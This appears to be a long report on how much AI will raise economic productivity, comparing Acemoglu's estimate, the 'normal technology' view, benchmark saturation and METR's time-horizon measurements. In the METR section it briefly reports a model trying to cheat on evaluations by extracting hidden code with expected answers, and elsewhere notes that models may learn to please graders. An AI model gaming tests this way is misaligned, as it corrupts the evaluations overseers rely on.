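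The approximation is very accurate for changes as small as Acemoglu's, so it does not explain his low result. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, multiplying the inputs gives 14.4 percent, close to the 13.4 percent from their full model. The approximation fails badly only for changes as large as transformative AI would involve, so the formula cannot be used to rule out such changes.

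### The OECD and Goldman Sachs

Two institutional forecasts fall between Acemoglu's figure and explosive growth. AI Frontiers reports that in models from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, AI raises annual productivity growth by barely more than 0.5 percentage points, while the bank Goldman Sachs expects an increase of 1.5 points. Over a decade, these gains would raise productivity by about 5 and 16 percent respectively.

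If AI saved 14.4 percent per task, Acemoglu's figure, it would have to affect about 35 percent of the economy to produce the OECD's total and more than 100 percent to produce Goldman's. A larger share of tasks alone therefore cannot explain Goldman's total. Goldman's economists assumed that AI could take over about a quarter of current work. They also forecast labour productivity, which rises when workers get more equipment as well as when technology improves. Their ten-year period begins after adoption has become widespread.

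The two forecasts differ most over adoption. The OECD expects regulation, licensing and liability to slow it. For example, a hospital that wants software to read scans must deal with device rules, insurers' payment codes and liability when the software misses a tumour. Goldman treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and expects firms to invest in whatever earns a return. It forecast a 7 percent gain in world output over ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*. Better test scores do little to settle this disagreement, because both sides already accept that AI does useful work.

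### Old models and missing channels

Critics of Acemoglu's estimate point out that its inputs describe the models of 2023. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the estimated saving per task using experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. The paper projects this trend forward to get an average productivity gain of 175.1 percent per task. It multiplies that gain by the share of tasks affected (19.9 percent) and by labour's share (57 percent), which gives a total productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's result.

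Newer models account for only a small part of the difference. The calculation omits Acemoglu's requirement that automation be profitable, which excluded 77 percent of the exposed tasks. It also uses a productivity gain where he used a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175.1 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time, and the cost of a task cannot fall by more than 100 percent. With a 64 percent saving applied only to the 23 percent of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, the same inputs give about 1.7 percent. The newer models raise the estimate to about two and a half times Acemoglu's, and any larger increase depends on how many more tasks become profitable to automate.

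Another objection is that the formula omits some possible gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from the four ways in which Acemoglu says AI can raise productivity: automating tasks that people do now, helping people do their tasks better, making machines better at work they already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two. It excludes new products, new kinds of work, and faster research, which could keep adding to growth after the savings on existing tasks had run out.

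New tasks could matter a great deal over several decades. Acemoglu himself says in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026) that tasks created since the Second World War account for about 40 to 50 percent of the work people do in the United States today. Omitting new tasks matters less over ten years, because new occupations take time to grow.

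### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. In May 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that his view was much the same as two years earlier because studies had yet to find a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs, Digital Today reports. In June he again forecast a total factor productivity gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, in an interview published as *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg 2026). His original forecast covered the decade to about 2034, so giving the same figure for the decade to 2036 implies that two years of great improvement in language models had not changed his inputs. The productivity data give him some support. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far.

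His essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) translated, predicts that AI will fully replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. He compares AI to speech recognition. By 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate, yet consumers gained almost nothing from it for two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. The comparison is weaker support for his point about adoption than he suggests, since a program that gets one word in twenty wrong may not have been good enough.

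Acemoglu thinks AI could achieve much more if developers built it to extend what workers can do. He told Lichtenberg that large gains would have to come from the new tasks workers could then take on. In a remark that the MIT Stone Center reproduced, he called the marketing of AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition". In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he describes AI as "potentially very important and transformative" but suspects that current models are "a brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more often as people demand more of them. The economist Joshua Gans replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent.

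In July 2026 more than 200 economists signed a statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Acemoglu, the economist best known for forecasting modest gains, among the signatories. The statement describes the transformation only as a possibility, so he could sign it and still expect a gain of about half a percent, but his signature does mean that he considers a transformation possible enough to prepare for.

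## The view that the gains will be large but slow

Flat productivity figures support Acemoglu only if large gains would have appeared by now, and many researchers think it is too early to expect them. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Some are economists who study what firms must build before a new technology raises productivity. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make a similar forecast from their study of the obstacles to putting AI to use.

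### Electricity and computers

A general-purpose technology spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that AI may be one. In their account, such a technology has great potential from the start, but firms must rethink how they organise production to realise it.

Electrification is the standard example of large but slow gains. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine and left everything else in place. Narayanan says in his July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that this "drop-in replacement" did not work. Baily, Byrne and colleagues say in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) that even a simple swap usually saved energy. The larger gains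 came when owners put motors wherever they needed power and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Narayanan puts the delay at 40 years and adds that factories needed new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws.

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), note that engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but that the productivity surge came about fifty years later.

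The faster productivity growth did not last. Syverson reported in a 2022 talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that Australian labour productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2021. Growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. If 1.2 percent was Australia's underlying rate, the faster growth from 1995 to 2004 left its output per hour about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. That gain is between the OECD's and Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecasts for AI. So even if AI repeats the history of computing, a long wait could be followed by a gain far smaller than the industrial revolution's.

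### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve arises because national statistics count a new machine as investment but mostly leave out the retraining and reorganisation that a firm needs to use it well. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors show how this omission makes productivity figures too low at first and too high later.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign its work around AI. In the third year the ten return to production, and the firm makes 120 units.

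| Year | Workers on production | Workers redesigning the firm | Measured productivity | Productivity with hidden assets counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 115 |

In years 1 and 2 the firm appears to have become 10 percent less productive, because the statistics don't count the assets that ten of its workers are building. The error reverses in year 3, when the firm starts using them. It gave up 20 units of output to build these assets. If they earn a return of 25 percent a year, they account for 5 of the 20 extra units, as a new machine would, and the other 15 are a true gain in efficiency. Measured productivity therefore rises by a third, from 90 to 120, when the true gain is 15 percent.

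A firm that spent the same twenty worker-years on a system its staff never used would have the same figures for years 1 and 2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the missing assets. If a firm's market value rises by more than the firm spent on equipment, they attribute the difference to hidden assets built alongside the equipment. This method is least reliable during a boom, when investors' mistaken hopes also raise share prices.

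Their estimates for computing show how much growth official statistics can miss. Counting the hidden assets raises the level of US TFP 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, so the official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. An error of that size could conceal all of the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu forecasts from AI, but nothing close to explosive growth. The J-curve is therefore a good reason to expect little from the statistics so far if AI's gains are building gradually, but it does not plausibly explain why a growth explosion that had already begun would be missing from them.

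### A higher level or faster growth

Economists distinguish between a level effect, which raises output once, and a growth effect, which is a lasting increase in the growth rate. Baily and his co-authors use the light bulb as their example of a level effect. Better lighting made work safer and easier, so productivity grew faster while bulbs were spreading. Once every workplace had them, growth returned to its old rate, though output per hour stayed higher.

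The table compares two hypothetical cases for an economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. In one, AI raises output by 20 percent over 20 years and then adds nothing more. In the other, AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 2.5 percent.

| Years after the start | Extra output from the one-time rise | Extra output from faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% |
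| 40 | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 20% | 63% |

For the first 20 years, the one-time rise produces growth of 2.9 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent under a lasting increase in the growth rate. The lasting increase overtakes the one-time rise only after about 37 years. A productivity boom in the 2030s would therefore show that AI was useful, but not whether growth would stay high.

Baily and his co-authors think generative AI's effect on productivity will last longer than the light bulb's did, for two reasons. As a general-purpose technology like the electric dynamo, it should prompt a series of further inventions, each of which gives productivity another temporary lift. They also see signs that, like the compound microscope, it is an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper and so raises growth for much longer. They point to products built on language models, including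 agents that handle medical appointments and insurance claims, and to heavy use of the models by programmers and scientists.

They are stricter about what counts as improvement in the technology itself. Labour productivity rises only when people can do more at the same cost, so a better benchmark score doesn't count if the developer achieved it by spending more. Much of the early progress came from spending more. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) in 2018 to as many as 175 billion in 2020. Falling costs are better evidence of improvement. A dollar spent on graphics chips bought nearly sixty times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2007, and through 2024 the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months.

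Baily and colleagues nevertheless see a wide range of plausible outcomes for both the size and the timing of the gain. One of their reasons is that machine learning and other digital technologies already contribute to today's growth, and that contribution may be fading. Generative AI would then have to match it just to keep growth where it is. Unchanged growth of 2 percent in 2035 could therefore mean either that AI had failed or that it had prevented a slowdown.

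### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same slow process as earlier normal technologies such as electricity and the internet, not that its effects will be minor. In his keynote Narayanan describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, and expects the change to take a couple of decades.

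They divide the process into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own measure and its own limits on speed:

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | language models | benchmarks | researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | trials of how much users gain | unreliable results |
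| Early adoption | people building simple apps | surveys | learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | software made for each user | economic indicators | organisations, laws and norms |

On this account, benchmark scores are evidence only about methods. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. Safety concerns slow the later stages, when methods are put to use, most where mistakes can do serious harm. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed in real use. It also reports that self-driving cars took longer than expected because unusual situations kept arising. Slow adoption can also slow progress in methods. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people let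 it work.

The last stage involves changes that no single firm can make. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They conclude that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should much change anyone's opinion of their view, because they expect slow effects even if ability keeps rising fast. In the terms of the first section, they assign such news a likelihood ratio close to one.

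They don't hold to this completely. The guide describes a plan to track when agents cross ability thresholds that it calls necessary, though not always sufficient, for a transformation. If the thresholds are necessary, crossing them must make a transformation somewhat more likely. The two also accept that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### What they said in 2026

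Narayanan and Kapoor's main example in 2026 was software, where agents had spread fastest. In June, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, they described the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing the code, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for the result. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that better models alone won't compress the other two.

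Narayanan estimated in July that coding was perhaps a third of an engineer's job to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, each engineer could produce 1.5 times as much. Any further gain depends on the rest of the job, which he thinks may be growing. But Baily and his co-authors describe agents that already run tests, which Narayanan counts as part of delivery rather than coding. If agents also take over integration and maintenance, better models will have shortened more of the job than coding.

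He gave unreliability as one reason for the slow uptake of agents. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks is useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, but much less useful if any task might fail. His team found that accuracy rose steeply over roughly two years of model releases from three leading companies, while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicted that AI will do every task people can specify precisely enough. People would keep the work that lacks a specification, such as deciding what to do next. If he is right, AI will eventually do far more than the 4.6 percent of the economy's work in Acemoglu's estimate.

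In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a research organisation to study these bottlenecks, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They again called advanced AI transformative and said that human and organisational change would limit its pace more than progress in capabilities would.

### Whether AI can spread faster than electricity

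An obvious weakness of the comparison with factories is that nobody has to rewire a building to use a chatbot. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". The economic effect depends on how much people use a model and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

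That example also supports their critics. The guide reports that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to use one. This product change removed an obstacle that might have lasted years if millions of people had needed to change their habits. The guide also plays down ChatGPT's early growth, noting that it apparently went from 100 million users to only 200 million in the following year, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

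Unlike electric motors, AI might also do part of the work needed to adopt it. Much of what the firm in the J-curve example had to build consists of documents, software and training, which language models can help produce. If AI did half of the building work, the firm would need ten worker-years instead of twenty, and its higher output could begin a year sooner. This reply is strong for offices that mainly need to reorganise their files and procedures, but weaker where the delay comes from a regulator's decision or a medical trial, which Narayanan says can take 10 to 15 years. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

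The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. For any task AI still cannot do, theahura suggests that developers could pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. If recordings of good judgement are enough to teach it, this would answer Narayanan's claim that people will keep the unspecified work. It would not settle how quickly the gains would arrive, because an AI able to run a hospital would still need permission to do so.

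### What would count against it

Both versions of the slow view predict little growth in measured productivity at first, but for different reasons. On the J-curve account, firms are already spending heavily on assets that the statistics don't count. Narayanan says that adaptation has not really started, even in software. If he is right, firms have built few of those assets, and productivity is flat because little has changed. Evidence on how much firms spend on reorganisation could help decide between the two explanations long before the gains arrive.

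The view would also be wrong if the gains arrived much faster than expected, which would strengthen the case for transformation within a few decades, or if they never arrived, which would mean Acemoglu was right. Narayanan and Kapoor have made one dated prediction, that 2027 will look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. A 40-year delay counted from ChatGPT's release would end in 2062, which is too late to be a useful test.

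The view can be tested sooner in the fields that adopted AI first. Narayanan speculates that companies may one day make their own software instead of buying it. If most companies did so by 2030, adaptation in software would have taken a few years, not decades. Economy-wide productivity growth of 5 percent or more before 2035 would be stronger evidence against the view, since it would mean that reorganisation had not held back the rest of the economy either.

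The J-curve account would be much less plausible if firms that reorganised around AI in the mid-2020s were no more productive by the early 2030s than similar firms that had not. The example firm needed two years before its gains appeared, and real firms may need five or more, but early adopters can't stay in the building phase indefinitely. Narayanan also compares AI with the internet, which he notes in his World Bank slides now mediates most knowledge work but has had only a small effect on productivity. If AI follows the same path, its gains will arrive slowly, as this view predicts, but they won't be large.

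## What benchmarks and task-length measurements show

Proponents of all three views accept that language models have improved quickly since 2022, but the improvement has become difficult to measure because benchmarks become saturated. A benchmark is saturated once the best models answer nearly all of its questions correctly, since even a better model cannot then score much higher.

### Saturated benchmarks

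Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that individual benchmarks saturate faster and faster, and that designers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. Scores on such a benchmark start very low however well the models do on other tasks, so the steep climb that follows partly reflects how the designers chose the questions.

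By September 2026 even very hard tests had reached this point. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. By then the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Those solutions are stronger evidence of ability than any score, because an open problem has no known answer that the model could have seen in training.

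A score also depends on how the test is set up. OpenAI reported 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used its own standard harness, software that lets the model carry notes forward as it plays.

Harder replacement benchmarks are expensive to build. In 2024 many academics were shocked that GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 software tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task to measure how long it takes would require at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

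### Training on checkable answers

The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 answered immediately. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program rewards successful attempts.

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to one mathematics problem, and a program finds that four of the final answers match the known one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution did 0.75 better than average and each wrong one 0.25 worse. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Over many problems, habits such as checking a result or trying a second method become more common without anyone writing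 out the reasoning for the model to copy, because solutions that include them are right more often.

If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a cheap way to judge many attempts.

In mathematics and programming, success is clearly defined and quick to check. A computer can compare two numbers or run a program's tests in seconds. By contrast, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but a model may then learn what pleases the grader. Automatic tests are imperfect too. According to METR's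 *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes from recent agents that pass one popular benchmark's tests.

The pattern of progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

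Korinek's view is that models advance steadily from easier tasks to harder ones, while Acemoglu's is that they improve mainly where success is easy to measure. Faster progress in mathematics and code does little to decide between them, because we would expect it if either view were right. Progress in work without an answer key would be more informative.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, trace the method to item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that

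expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an older model took only an easy benchmark and scored 88 percent, while a newer one took only a hard benchmark and also scored 88 percent. A third model took both and scored 98 percent on the easy one and 73 percent on the hard one. Given the third model's scores, the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult than the easy one under the formula. The newer model's ability is therefore 3 units higher than the older model's, although their scores are the same.

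A single overall score can hide large differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167.

The index also has no natural unit. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature. A rise from 160 to 165 might be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 120 to 125, so the index is better for ranking models than for showing whether progress is speeding up. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the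 top of the index on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures ability by the time a task takes a skilled person. For the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took a few seconds. A nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

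The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

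Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. From these results METR fits a curve for each agent:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor.

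OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. METR calculates the 80 percent horizon from the same curve, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is 0.86, and an agent like o3 would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take a person 22 minutes, 50 percent of those that take 110 minutes and 20 percent of those that take about nine hours.

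### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, this horizon doubled about every 207 days for the leading models. The 80 percent horizon grew at almost the same rate.

In January 2026 METR revised its estimates. It expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These are some of the revised figures:

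| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon, in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

On METR's new task suite, the doubling time for task length since 2019 is still about seven months. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old suite, and since 2024 it is 89 days. METR attributes the change from 165 to 131 days mainly to the new tasks, which lowered its estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others take.

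In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the outside researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because every one could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

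Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration since then, but not the progress after early 2025, when the best horizons were already about an hour.

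By 2026 the original tasks were becoming too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by Ajeya Cotra, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. In May METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The result of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

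METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to the 24 hours Cotra had thought too low, though the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the seven-month rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January revision, had found the same tenfold pace. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because that share of the budget could then no longer grow much faster than the total. METR's November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

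### Extending the trend

If a trend continues, the time until models reach a longer horizon is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A work month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the 27-hour horizon, so reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. The table also shows the dates for 80 percent success, assuming that the 80 percent horizon is still a fifth of the 27-hour horizon, or 5.4 hours.

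| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50 percent success | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year, 50 percent success | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Work month, 80 percent success | 5.0 | 18 months (spring 2028) | 35 months (autumn 2029) |
| Work year, 80 percent success | 8.5 | 31 months (mid-2029) | 60 months (late 2031) |

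The growth rate affects these dates more than the starting point does. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, every date projected at the faster rate would be only about four months later. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the 50 percent horizon would reach one work year almost two years later.

In a similar extrapolation in 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work by mid-2029. They noted that if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would move up to 2027 or even late 2026. So far, progress has been closer to the faster trend. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an agent that can handle month-long tasks might be able to learn how a company works, as new employees do. They could not rule out that such an agent would transform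 society even if it succeeded only half the time.

An exponential curve fits the measurements well, but that doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue for tasks far longer than any in the suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task has to be one connected piece of work. Finding a fault in a complicated system can count, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones, but a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Timing people on a year-long task of the connected kind would be very expensive, so researchers may never measure a work-year horizon as directly as they measured a one-hour horizon.

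### Limits of the measure

METR cautions that a horizon of 27 hours describes how difficult a task is for people, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 27 hours are also based on a person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same held for a 27-hour task, an experienced employee would need between 1.5 and 5.4 hours, and an employer deciding whether to use an agent would care about that shorter time.

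Nearly all of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some occupation were a hundred times shorter than 27 hours, it would be 16 minutes. That occupation would be two years behind software if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and nearly four years behind if they doubled every seven months. Either delay is short for anyone expecting transformation within decades, but both estimates assume that progress is as fast as in software even in fields where developers cannot easily check the answers.

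Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

An agent's value to a firm also depends on how often it fails and how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent costs almost nothing to run and succeeds half the time on a task that would take an employee 27 hours. If the employee can check each attempt in two hours, each success takes an average of four hours of checking and saves the firm 23. If a check takes 14 hours, each success takes 28 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent. This assumes that a failed task is worth trying again, which is often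 untrue. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore recur on the same tasks, which partly answers Narayanan's complaint about unreliable agents, but a firm would still need to know in advance which tasks those are.

METR did not choose its tasks to represent the work employers pay for, so a doubling of the time horizon could let AI do much more of the economy's work or very little more.

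### Tasks without an answer key

The November report also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

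Models have also improved at designing evaluations, one of the tasks where their results are weaker. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This is some evidence for Korinek's view that hard tasks differ from easy ones only in degree, and against a firm barrier between checkable work and work that depends on judgement. But it is much weaker than the evidence from software, because it rests on expert opinion about a few tasks and gives no doubling time to extrapolate. Matt Putz, a co-author of the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

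Designing a good evaluation is also only a small part of research. OpenAI says its models do less well on the wider range of tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the horizon at 80 percent success is 33 times shorter inside OpenAI than extrapolations from benchmark scores imply.

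## Whether test results carry over to real work

Naam could make that estimate because OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at work its own staff need done. These success rates are a more direct guide to economic value than benchmark scores, but they are harder to interpret because nobody chose the tasks to be comparable from month to month and OpenAI sells the agents it is reporting on.

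### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's research

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents to write code, watch training runs and sort out technical faults. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In November the company revised its method and counted the tasks that agents finished without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

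| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run for problems, but only 25 percent of requests to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users.

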